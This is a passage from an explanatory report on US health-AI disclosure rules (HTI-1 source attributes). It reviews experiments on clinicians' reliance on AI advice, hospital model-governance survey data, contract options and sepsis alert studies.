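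Doctors' experience and the type of decision seemed to matter more. Doctors who already knew AI well or had used it rated the tool's effect on care 0.35 points higher. Doctors deciding about a drug trusted the tool less than those deciding about a referral.

This is evidence against both the hope that basic facts will change how doctors use a tool and the fear that they will falsely reassure doctors. But only about 4% of the sampled doctors took part, and the added facts did not include outside testing or known limitations, which are probably the most likely to discourage a doctor from using a tool. The researchers also didn't score the decisions as right or wrong, so they couldn't tell whether the facts helped doctors tell good advice from bad.

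Patients may respond more than doctors do to information about a model. In an earlier pilot by the same team, a slightly fuller description of a tool made patients more comfortable with its use. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) reports two survey experiments on a label for a heart device. Patients' trust rose most when the label mentioned supervision by their care provider, regulatory approval, high performance and the benefit that AI added. They cared less about whether validation was external or internal, though HTI-1 devoted several fields to that distinction.

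### When ratings and choices diverge

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians can rate a tool lower and still follow it more. Their study, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, included 121 clinicians who see patients remotely. Each clinician diagnosed four cases of sore throat using the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat, and then four more using an AI prediction based on a photograph of the throat.

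The researchers randomly assigned what appeared beside the AI's prediction. One group of 39 saw the model's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values next to those of the rapid strep test. This information is close to what a good performance field under HTI-1 could have contained.

| Measure | Centor score | AI with performance figures |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% |
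| Rated trust, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 |
| Rated understanding, out of 7 | 5.20 | 4.68 |
| Patients without strep whom clinicians would send for a test | 30% | 45% |

The clinicians followed the AI more often while trusting it less, and they showed their doubts by asking for more tests. But much of the rise in agreement probably came from the format of the advice. The AI gave a positive or negative result, while the Centor score gave a probability of only 11% to 17% even for patients who had strep, which a clinician could reasonably interpret as negative.

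The experiment also can't show what the performance figures added, because every group that saw the AI's prediction saw some supporting information. Groups that saw explanations instead of the figures were about as good at spotting strep as those that saw the figures. The AI's advice was always correct, so nobody could use the figures to reject a wrong prediction.

An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), varied only the stated source of the advice that doctors received. The participants, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, each diagnosed eight cases from chest X-rays. Every case came with advice, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system.

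Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Wrong advice misled both radiologists and other doctors, whatever its supposed source. Each doctor saw two cases with wrong advice, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis in both. Only 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others resisted the wrong advice both times. None of the measured personal characteristics predicted who would be misled, so a hospital could not easily identify the staff who most needed a warning.

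Later work also found that wrong advice strongly influences radiologists. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a pilot study of lung cancer detection, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers handled the AI results.

Most research on trust still depends on ratings. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so by asking participants about it. If Gaube's team had only asked radiologists for ratings, they would have concluded that radiologists discount advice from AI. AMIA's report that doctors distrust tools they can't inspect is likewise a poor guide to how those doctors would respond to an alert.

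### Explanations of one prediction

An explanation of a prediction is specific to one patient, so it could in theory show the clinician that the prediction rests on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised survey published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital doctors, the survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and showed each clinician nine patients with acute respiratory failure. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, reports that the clinicians worked in 13 states and saw six AI predictions, three of them systematically biased.

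The 457 participants, who were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had driven the prediction. For the biased models, the map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

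Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points. The figure for biased predictions with explanations is from *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology news report by AuntMinnieEurope. The others are from *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account by Malcom and Smith.

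| Prediction | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. If the same effects held on a ward, predictions without explanations would lower accuracy overall once more than about one in five were biased. The researchers concluded that explanations, which reduced the loss only slightly, did not protect clinicians from the bias.

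The clinicians had to notice that the heat map highlighted the wrong area and then work out what that meant. A plain warning, such as "this model overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in patients over 80", would have spared them both steps, and it would have fit naturally in HTI-1's field on known risks. Jabbour's team did not test such a warning. A developer could write one only after finding the bias, which requires testing the model on the affected patients.

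Newer evidence from medical imaging has not made explanations look much more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The second gain was not statistically significant.

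Models that use a patient's record are closer to a sepsis score, and studies of how to explain them disagree. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool that helps UK clinicians decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The 23 participants judged five invented patients with the tool's score alone, then five more with an explanation added. The explanation showed which of the patient's results had raised or lowered the score. It also plotted past patients by score and outcome, so clinicians could see that the tool had sometimes given low scores to patients who later died.

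Ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly. The past errors on the plot are a form of performance information, so this result is consistent with Kim's, although 23 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers also saw signs that explanations made some participants rely too much on the tool, but in other respects reduced automatic acceptance and helped with ambiguous cases.

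By contrast, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, found that explanations raised trust. They showed 39 nurses and doctors three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether an inpatient will deteriorate:

- which measurements had contributed most to the score;
- which changes in the measurements would have brought the patient below the high-risk threshold;
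- which conditions were enough by themselves to keep the patient above it.

All three increased trust and understanding, and the list of contributions did so most.

The two teams asked different questions, which may explain the disagreement. Wysocki compared participants' ratings of the tool before and after they saw explanations. Brown asked participants how far they agreed that an explanation had increased their trust, a wording that encourages agreement. The model also correctly identified all five of Brown's patients as high risk, so more trust was appropriate in every case. Brown's participants didn't have to accept or reject a prediction, so the study can't show whether the same explanations would have made a wrong prediction more convincing.

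### Warnings and the wording of advice

A warning about a particular prediction could help clinicians decide when to rely on the model. For example, the record software can identify patients who still lack the blood count that Epic's revised sepsis model needs, so it could show a warning for those patients only. HTI-1's limitations field could describe this problem only for the model as a whole.

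How much a warning helps depends on how well it picks out the wrong predictions. Suppose software marks 20 of the 100 predictions in the opening example as doubtful, and clinicians reject those and accept the rest. If 12 of the marked predictions are wrong, the clinicians make 84 correct decisions. If only four are wrong, about what random marking would produce, they make 68. Rejecting all the marked predictions leads to more correct decisions than accepting every prediction only if more than half of the marked predictions are wrong.

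Clinicians say they want this kind of information. Of Wysocki's 23 participants, 22 wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, and more of them felt strongly about this than about anything else the researchers asked about. Gaube and colleagues found that doctors felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, even though they often followed bad advice. A signal that the system was unsure might have prompted some of them to look again.

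The evidence on whether such signals work is mixed. Strong and colleagues counted 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38, researchers reported that these made predictions easier to interpret or improved diagnosis. In 22, they found that the format mattered, because some displays added mental effort or led people to assume more certainty than the AI had. At least seven studies are in both groups.

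The wording of the advice can also affect how much clinicians rely on it. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public in 2021. Participants read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

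Some participants got no advice. Others got advice from a language model that was either unbiased or biased towards recommending the police for African-American or Muslim men. For some of them, the advice was an instruction, such as to call for police help. For others, the software only flagged a risk of violence.

Without advice, clinicians showed no bias. With biased instructions, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With biased flags, neither difference was significant.

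The researchers also measured how strongly the advice itself affected clinicians. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that a recommendation or flag did not influence the decision to call the police.

| Form of advice | Even-handed model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |

Clinicians followed the model's instructions about equally whether it was biased or not. When they saw flags instead, they gave some weight to the unbiased model and none to the biased one, which looks like appropriate reliance. But the flags also weakened the unbiased model's influence, so part of the protection against bias came from clinicians relying less on either model. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have noticed the bias because the biased model recommended calling the police implausibly often. If so, a subtler bias might still have influenced their decisions.

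Adam's results suggest that the type of output, which was one of the source attributes, affects how clinicians respond. But the results concern advice shown on the screen, and describing the output in a separate document might not have the same effect.

### Feedback on past accuracy

Three recent experiments give little reason to be confident that clinicians can work out when a model is reliable by learning the outcome of each prediction.

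In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 invented cases each to 59 nurses and nine doctors. Every case came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, which were correct in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost ten points.

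Clinicians rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, before learning that the recommendations were wrong, but they still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16% of the correct recommendations, or 13% if unanswered cases are left out instead of counted as rejections.

Participants did not clearly get better at rejecting wrong recommendations with experience. The first wrong recommendation came in the fifth case, after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Across the ten wrong recommendations that followed, the acceptance rate was 51%. Prompt and unambiguous feedback, which clinicians on wards rarely get, was not enough to stop people accepting errors. Feedback may still have helped, since the later cases may have been harder to judge and there was no group without feedback for comparison.

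Whether such clinicians improve on a model depends on how often the model is right. Choudhury's participants responded correctly 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every output. If they had accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones at the same rates with the model in the opening example, which is right 80% of the time, they would have made 77 correct decisions out of 100, three fewer than by accepting every output.

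Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed how clinicians' own choices can keep them from noticing a model's errors. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately after their decision.

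Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. Leaving more of the second group untreated would have meant about five fewer recoveries among its 30 patients.

Because the doctors treated the two groups differently, the outcomes appeared to confirm the labels. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. To notice that this was misleading, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but the doctors generally failed to realise this and still trusted the labels.

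A sepsis score could create the same illusion, because staff look harder for sepsis in flagged patients and so find more of it. The outcomes staff see may therefore mislead them, which strengthens the case for a hospital to calculate a model's accuracy and tell them the result. Vinas and colleagues did not test whether doctors would believe such a summary.

*Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* (Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback about the doctors' accuracy instead of the model's. Ten cardiologists in Japan judged whether each of 44 patients had had an irregular heart rhythm for more than a year, first alone and then with a model's answer. Another ten did the same after seeing how poorly the first ten had done.

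| Group | Correct alone | Correct with the model | Answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten cardiologists | 63.9% | 71.6% | 17.3% |
| Ten who had seen the first group's results | 59.8% | 68.2% | 20.9% |

The model was right in 82% of cases, so both groups would have done better by copying it. Learning how often their colleagues had been wrong did not make the second group defer to the model more, but with so few cardiologists, the study could have detected only a large change.

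The reported averages also imply that the first group of cardiologists rejected about 17% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and the second group about 21% and 20%. Their overrides were therefore almost unrelated to whether the model was right. They had also seen an explanation of each prediction, but the explanations evidently did not help them much in choosing which predictions to reject.

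### How far survey results carry over to a ward

None of these experiments took place during live care. But because the researchers usually knew the right answer and controlled what each participant saw, they could distinguish reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice, which hospital records seldom allow.

Participants also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which tested explained advice on 117 non-radiologists and 106 radiologists, acknowledges that this may have changed how much doctors relied on the advice. The direction of the change is hard to guess, because someone with nothing at stake might accept advice to finish sooner, or reject it more readily than they would with a real patient.

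These studies also set the share of wrong predictions artificially. It was zero in Gomez's AI cases, a quarter in Gaube's, and just over half in Choudhury's. At Michigan, 88% of the alerts from the original Epic sepsis model were false. Clinicians who know that nearly nine in ten alerts are false may respond very differently from those who see a smaller share of errors, so an effect measured at one error rate may not hold at another.

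Surveys also tend to offer clinicians fewer choices than they have on a ward. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care clinicians often accepted part of an AI system's advice, rejected part of it or waited. A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can repeat the vital signs or ask a doctor to order a lactate test. Information about a model that prompts a quick check could be valuable even if it never leads a clinician to reject advice they would otherwise have accepted, and an experiment that records only acceptance or rejection would miss this.

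Unlike a ward nurse, survey participants have the information in front of them when they make a decision, and usually some time to read it. If the information makes no difference in a survey, as in Kim's, it is therefore unlikely to make much difference when clinicians have to click a link to see it. But a warning that works in a quiet 15-minute survey may still fail on a busy night shift.

Training clinicians to be critical of AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a narrative review, describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had received AI training. It also concludes that researchers have not established how often such errors cause harm in routine practice, or how much.

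A hospital could test the most promising form of disclosure by adding a line such as "about one alert in six is correct here" to sepsis alerts on randomly chosen wards and leaving the alerts on other wards unchanged. It would then compare how often staff in the two groups of wards acted on alerts for patients who had sepsis and on alerts for patients who didn't. If the line made staff equally less likely to act on both kinds of alert, it would have reduced their trust without improving their judgement.

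## Whether hospitals use disclosures to choose, test and switch off models

Before a hospital could print "about one alert in six is correct" beside a score, someone would have to calculate the figure and decide to show it. In many hospitals, a committee does this. A committee that read the source attributes could also change care without help from ward staff, by rejecting a model, changing its threshold or switching it off.

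### One attribute from purchase to monitoring

One HTI-1 field covered which patients the developer included in the training data and which it left out. For example, the developer of the hypothetical hospital's sepsis model might report there that it left out cancer patients.

Before buying, the committee would compare this entry with the hospital's own records. Cancer patients, on whom the developer has no training data, make up 100 of the hospital's 1,000 inpatients but 15 of the 50 who develop sepsis. The committee could ask for test results on cancer patients, consider a competing model, or buy this one and check it closely.

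During a silent test before launch, the entry would give the hospital's analysts a reason to count cancer patients separately. If the model flagged 40 of 50 septic patients, including 9 of the 15 with cancer (60%) and 31 of the other 35 (89%), the overall sensitivity of 80% would not show the gap between the two groups. With only 15 cases, the true sensitivity for cancer patients could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%, so the local test alone can't show how well the model works for them. But the developer's exclusion of cancer patients is a separate reason to expect poor results, and together they might persuade the committee to lower the threshold on the cancer ward or to keep relying on nurses' checks there.

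The entry remains useful once the model is running. If the hospital doubled its cancer service, the model's overall sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 75%, with no change in software or staff. A committee that knew about the exclusion would check the patient mix first. If the developer later retrained the model on cancer patients, the committee would know from the revised entry to test it again.

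All of this depends on an accurate entry and on an analyst who can count cases by ward.

### What committees are known to have done

Some governance programmes built the attributes into their procedures. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a governance handbook for academic medical centres, tells the centres to require the full set of attributes from the vendor of any AI tool they use with certified records. The handbook's checklist for new clinical tools lists this documentation as required.

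The handbook also tells centres to document the models they build themselves, and reports that several major programmes adopted model cards for that purpose. HTI-1 did not require hospitals to fill in the fields for their own models, so the handbook overstates the law. If its report is right, though, the rule led some hospitals to document more than it required. The handbook doesn't name these programmes or report whether the documents changed any decision.

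Hospitals have found faults in models and acted on them. The University of Michigan hospital's clinical AI committee switched off the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising spurious alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. The California Department of Justice describes another case, at the University of California San Francisco, where an algorithm predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could book two people into one slot. Clinics double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others.

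Both cases predate HTI-1, and in both the fault was discovered while the model was in use. They show that a hospital with enough expertise will act on evidence of poor performance, but they don't show that a vendor's document would prompt it to do so. ONC found no public examples of committees using the disclosures, but this is weak evidence that they don't, because a hospital that reads a vendor's entry and turns the product down has little reason to announce it.

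The entries may also not have been good enough to support such a decision. In Lu and colleagues' 2021 count, made before the mandate, the median Epic brief contained 39% of the applicable reporting items. Repeating the count on the 31 fields would show whether HTI-1 filled the gaps or mostly produced entries marked as unavailable. Researchers would need a hospital's help, because HTI-1 gave access to users, not the public.

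### How many hospitals test their models

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital technology, which the federal health IT office (ONC) funds. According to ONC's data brief on the results, 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals using these models in 2024, 66% had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating them, and only 3% named nobody responsible. Most hospitals that use such models therefore have the staff the attributes are intended for.

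The survey also asked whether hospitals had evaluated their models.

| Type of evaluation, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

By subtraction, about 3% of hospitals with predictive models reported testing none of them for accuracy, and about 5% reported testing none for bias. But one respondent in five did not know whether anyone had tested for bias, although the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's technology. In those hospitals, a vendor or head office may have done the testing, or nobody may have. Across all US hospitals, including those without models, about 50% use predictive models and test all or most of them for accuracy, and about 40% do so for bias.

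Using the 2023 survey, Nong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Health Affairs* that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's summary. ONC's figures for the same year are higher, at 80% and 73%, very probably because ONC counts testing differently. If only hospitals that tested all or most of their models count, ONC's figures fall to 63% and 44%, almost the same as Nong's. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses the same survey, also counts only those hospitals. Nong's 61% therefore doesn't mean that the other 39% tested nothing.

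Even the lower figures may overstate how much local testing hospitals do. The survey counts tests on data from "their hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could report a test on patients at its parent system's city hospital as local. Sepsis model results varied widely among the nine hospitals that Lyons's team studied, so such a test could be a poor guide to how a model performs at the rural hospital. The answers also cover every kind of predictive model. In 2024, 61% of these hospitals used models for billing and 67% for scheduling, so a hospital that had tested "most" of its models might not have tested its sepsis score. Nobody audits the answers, and only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024.

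These figures can't show HTI-1's effect, because ONC's latest round ran from April to September 2024, before the attributes became compulsory. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose by eight percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. Some hospitals may have been preparing for the rule, which ONC published in January 2024, but testing would probably have kept rising without it. A higher figure for 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that disclosure had worked.

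### The gap between hospitals

Use of predictive models differs widely by type of hospital, and the gaps barely narrowed between the two surveys.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive models, 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 46% | 50% |
| All others | 74% | 80% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% |
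| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 87% | 90% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 48% | 50% |

Healthcare Dive reported that, in Nong's study, hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, adds that critical access and rural hospitals, and those serving deprived areas, tested less. Nong said that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them, while hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf".

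The hospitals that rely most on vendors' models are also the least likely to test them, which affects who stood to gain from HTI-1. A small hospital with no analyst may have had only the vendor's entry to go on. A well-funded hospital might have built half of its models itself, and the attributes would have added a little to what its data scientists could find out themselves.

In the sepsis model example, even a hospital that could not count its own cases could act on the entry stating that cancer patients were excluded. It could keep the alerts off the cancer ward without any analysis, a decision it could not base on an AUC.

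The American Hospital Association has warned that gaps in technology can lead to gaps in care at rural and independent hospitals, and has urged hospitals to set up multidisciplinary oversight early. Many hospitals say they need help to do this. Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that when the Department of Health and Human Services asked the sector for its views on AI, respondents wanted support with governance and with evaluating tools.

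### Duties that remain after the removal

When ONC removed the attributes, it pointed to the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule as the right places for responsibility for algorithms. Neither requires a record vendor to describe its model to the hospital, as HTI-1 did. Voluntary guidance and a European law come closer to this requirement.

| Source | Who has to act | What they do | Who gets the information | Position in December 2026 |
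|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal nondiscrimination rule | Hospitals and other providers | Look for decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar inputs, and reduce the risk of discrimination | Nobody; the hospital has to find out | Binding |
| FDA device law | Makers of software that counts as a medical device | Label the product and, for riskier devices, submit evidence | The FDA and users | Binding, but many tools inside the record fall outside it |
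| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospitals that choose to follow it | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then monitor it | The hospital's own committee | Voluntary |
| Coalition for Health AI model card | Developers that choose to use it | Complete a standard summary of the model | Buyers | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI | Supply instructions that cover purpose, accuracy and limits | Hospitals and others using the system in the EU | Does not yet apply to AI in medical devices |

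The nondiscrimination rule puts the burden on hospitals, which know less about the tools than vendors do. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use protected characteristics as inputs, but the rule doesn't require vendors to answer its questions. The California Department of Justice therefore argued that removing the disclosure attributes would make compliance much harder. When the department asked hospitals about their tools, some said they had removed race from their data but reported no internal check on whether this had reduced or worsened bias.

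The search for inputs would also miss a tool like the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer studied. The general ban on discrimination would still cover it, but a hospital would first have to discover the problem. When the government issued the rule in 2024, it said it would judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable partly by what the developer had told the hospital about a tool's potential to discriminate. A hospital that received no information from the developer could therefore have a better excuse than one that ignored a warning.

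The FDA's authority over software depends on whether the software is legally a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions can fall outside the definition if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition calls for some openness towards clinicians, but the Act doesn't list specific fields to disclose, as HTI-1 does. Software that warns of sepsis should be hard to exempt, since the FDA's 2022 guidance gave such alerts as an example of a device. Even so, the original Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. The agency loosened parts of the 2022 guidance in January 2026.

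The FDA's latest work on AI is a discussion paper, which creates no duties, on devices that use generative AI. Generative AI creates text or images, so it does not include a sepsis score that outputs a number. The FDA published the paper in August 2026 and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supported that approach but wanted the FDA to leave out software that is not legally a device.

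*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 22 October that providers had used the same consultation to ask the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The providers argued that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. Four days after that report, ONC did the opposite by releasing the rule that ends record developers' federal duty to manage the risks of their predictive models.

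The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up formal governance, find out how a vendor validated a tool and checked it for bias, and monitor the tool after launch. As published, the guidance gives hospital committees a good reason to question vendors but doesn't oblige vendors to answer. It could matter a good deal if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals can't easily go without.

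The EU AI Act is the nearest equivalent to HTI-1 and is stricter in one respect. It requires providers of high-risk systems to state the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, whereas HTI-1 required disclosure only of "validity". Most diagnostic software that needs outside assessment under European device law would count as high-risk. The duty was originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. US hospitals have no rights under the Act, but a company that writes this information for its European customers could easily give it to American ones too.

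### Asking for the same facts by contract

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase agreements and again with every update to a model. A good contract could also go beyond the federal list, for example by requiring specific statistics for a sepsis score that HTI-1 did not. It could require notice before the developer changes the model, and it could let the hospital stop using the model without penalty if a local test goes badly, a right HTI-1 did not give hospitals.

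Hospitals can also use contracts to require disclosures about products that HTI-1 largely did not cover. In ONC's survey, 52% of the hospitals that used predictive models got some of them from third parties. A large health system that negotiates hard with every supplier could therefore know more about its models than it did under the federal rule.

A hospital should negotiate over the software that displays model information as well as the information itself. According to Pennic, the final rule ends developers' duties to maintain the screens that display source attributes and to review and update their contents. A vendor might leave the existing screens in place, but an entry written in 2025 could then go on describing a model that the vendor has since retrained. If the vendor removes them, hospitals that recorded their own models in those fields could lose the place where they keep that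 information.

Contract terms have little effect unless the buyer checks that the vendor meets them. Medicare, which has staff and leverage that few hospitals can match, did this in its pilot of AI-assisted treatment authorisation. In the first three months, the Medicare agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a portal that was not ready at launch, according to Nonalgorithmic. The agency did not announce the demands, and the details became public only when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

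A hospital can bargain best when it is choosing a supplier. For a model that comes with the health record system, that may happen only once in many years, because replacing the system is expensive and disruptive. Of hospitals with predictive models, 80% use some from their record vendor. If an independent hospital objects because its vendor discloses nothing about a sepsis score, it can switch off the score, but it can hardly threaten to change vendors.

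Small hospitals could negotiate jointly, through a purchasing group or a state association that drafts one standard clause for all its members. They could also benefit from what larger customers negotiate, because once a developer has calculated its model's performance for one large health system, sending the figures to other hospitals costs almost nothing. But the developer would be free to charge for the figures or refuse to share them, and the large system could not pass them on if it had agreed to keep the document confidential.

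## Alert overrides and patient outcomes

No study of sepsis alerts in live care appears to have varied what staff knew about the model and then counted overrides or deaths. Most studies compared patients whose alerts staff could see with patients who had no visible alert. These studies show how much an alert can change care and what makes staff respond to it.

Even this evidence is limited. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, covers 11 studies of machine learning alerts. Only three measured effects on care or patients as well as accuracy.

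### What an override rate counts

The same record of clinicians' clicks can produce very different override rates, depending on what counts as an override. TREWS, a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins, raised 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with its users, clinicians entered a judgement on 89% of the alerts and agreed in 38% of those cases that the patient had sepsis. The override rate was therefore 11% if only unanswered alerts count, but 66% if every alert without a clinician's agreement counts.

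When most alerts are false, the ideal override rate is high, but the exact rate depends on how researchers count sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Epic's original model raised alerts in 7,183 of them, and its positive predictive value was 7.6% when the researchers allowed six hours for sepsis to appear. By that measure, the ideal override rate was about 92%. But 2,253 of the flagged patients (31%) had sepsis at some point in the visit, and counting all of them lowers the ideal rate to 69%.

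Dismissing an accurate alert can also be harmless. In those two departments the median warning time was zero, so many alerts came after sepsis had begun, when staff may already have been treating it. A reviewer using a log that records only "dismissed" would count these cases as errors.

A low response rate to alerts is hard to interpret. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. It attributes the figure to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. Some of the other 87% were presumably false alarms that staff were right to ignore, but the figure doesn't show how many.

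To judge reliance, a hospital needs to know how often clinicians agree with alerts for patients who have sepsis and how often they agree for patients who don't. In the TREWS data, clinicians agreed with 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients whom researchers later classed as septic. The totals imply they agreed with about 25% of evaluated alerts for other patients. Clinicians were clearly telling many true alarms from false ones, although their treatment decisions may have influenced the records that researchers used to decide who had sepsis.

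### What staff saw in four studies

| Alert and setting | Patients compared | What staff saw | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, an emergency department in Cleveland | 598 | A flag without a score | Whether staff saw the flag and a pharmacist got a message |
| SCREEN, wards in five Saudi hospitals | 60,055 | A "possible sepsis alert" | Whether staff saw the alert |
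| COMPOSER, two emergency departments in San Diego | 6,217 with sepsis | A warning with the main reasons for that patient's score | Whether the patient came before or after the launch |
| TREWS, five hospitals in and around Maryland | 6,877 with sepsis | An alert that opened a page with the tool's analysis | How quickly clinicians confirmed the alert |

None of the researchers gave information about the model to some staff but not others, so these studies can't show whether such information helped.

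### The randomised test in Cleveland

The MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland had Epic's own performance figures before it used the company's model, but its staff wanted more evidence. In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a talk for hospital staff, Tarabichi (2021) noted that more than 100 institutions used the model and asked where the data were. A committee of emergency doctors, pharmacists and informatics specialists had the model run silently for nine months.

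At a threshold of five, the model flagged 89.5% of the patients with suspected infection who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care. Its positive predictive value for that outcome was 27%, and 54% of its alerts came before the patient received antibiotics. Tarabichi credited this local test with winning staff's confidence. Defenders of the source attributes describe this kind of governance work, but the figures that persuaded staff were the hospital's, not the vendor's.

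The committee then tested the alert itself. From August to December 2019, the last digit of each patient's internal number determined whether staff saw it. For half of the patients, the alert appeared on the department's tracking board and a pharmacist received a message. For the others, the software recorded the alert without notifying staff. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported the results.

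| Outcome | Flag hidden (313 patients) | Flag shown (285 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 |
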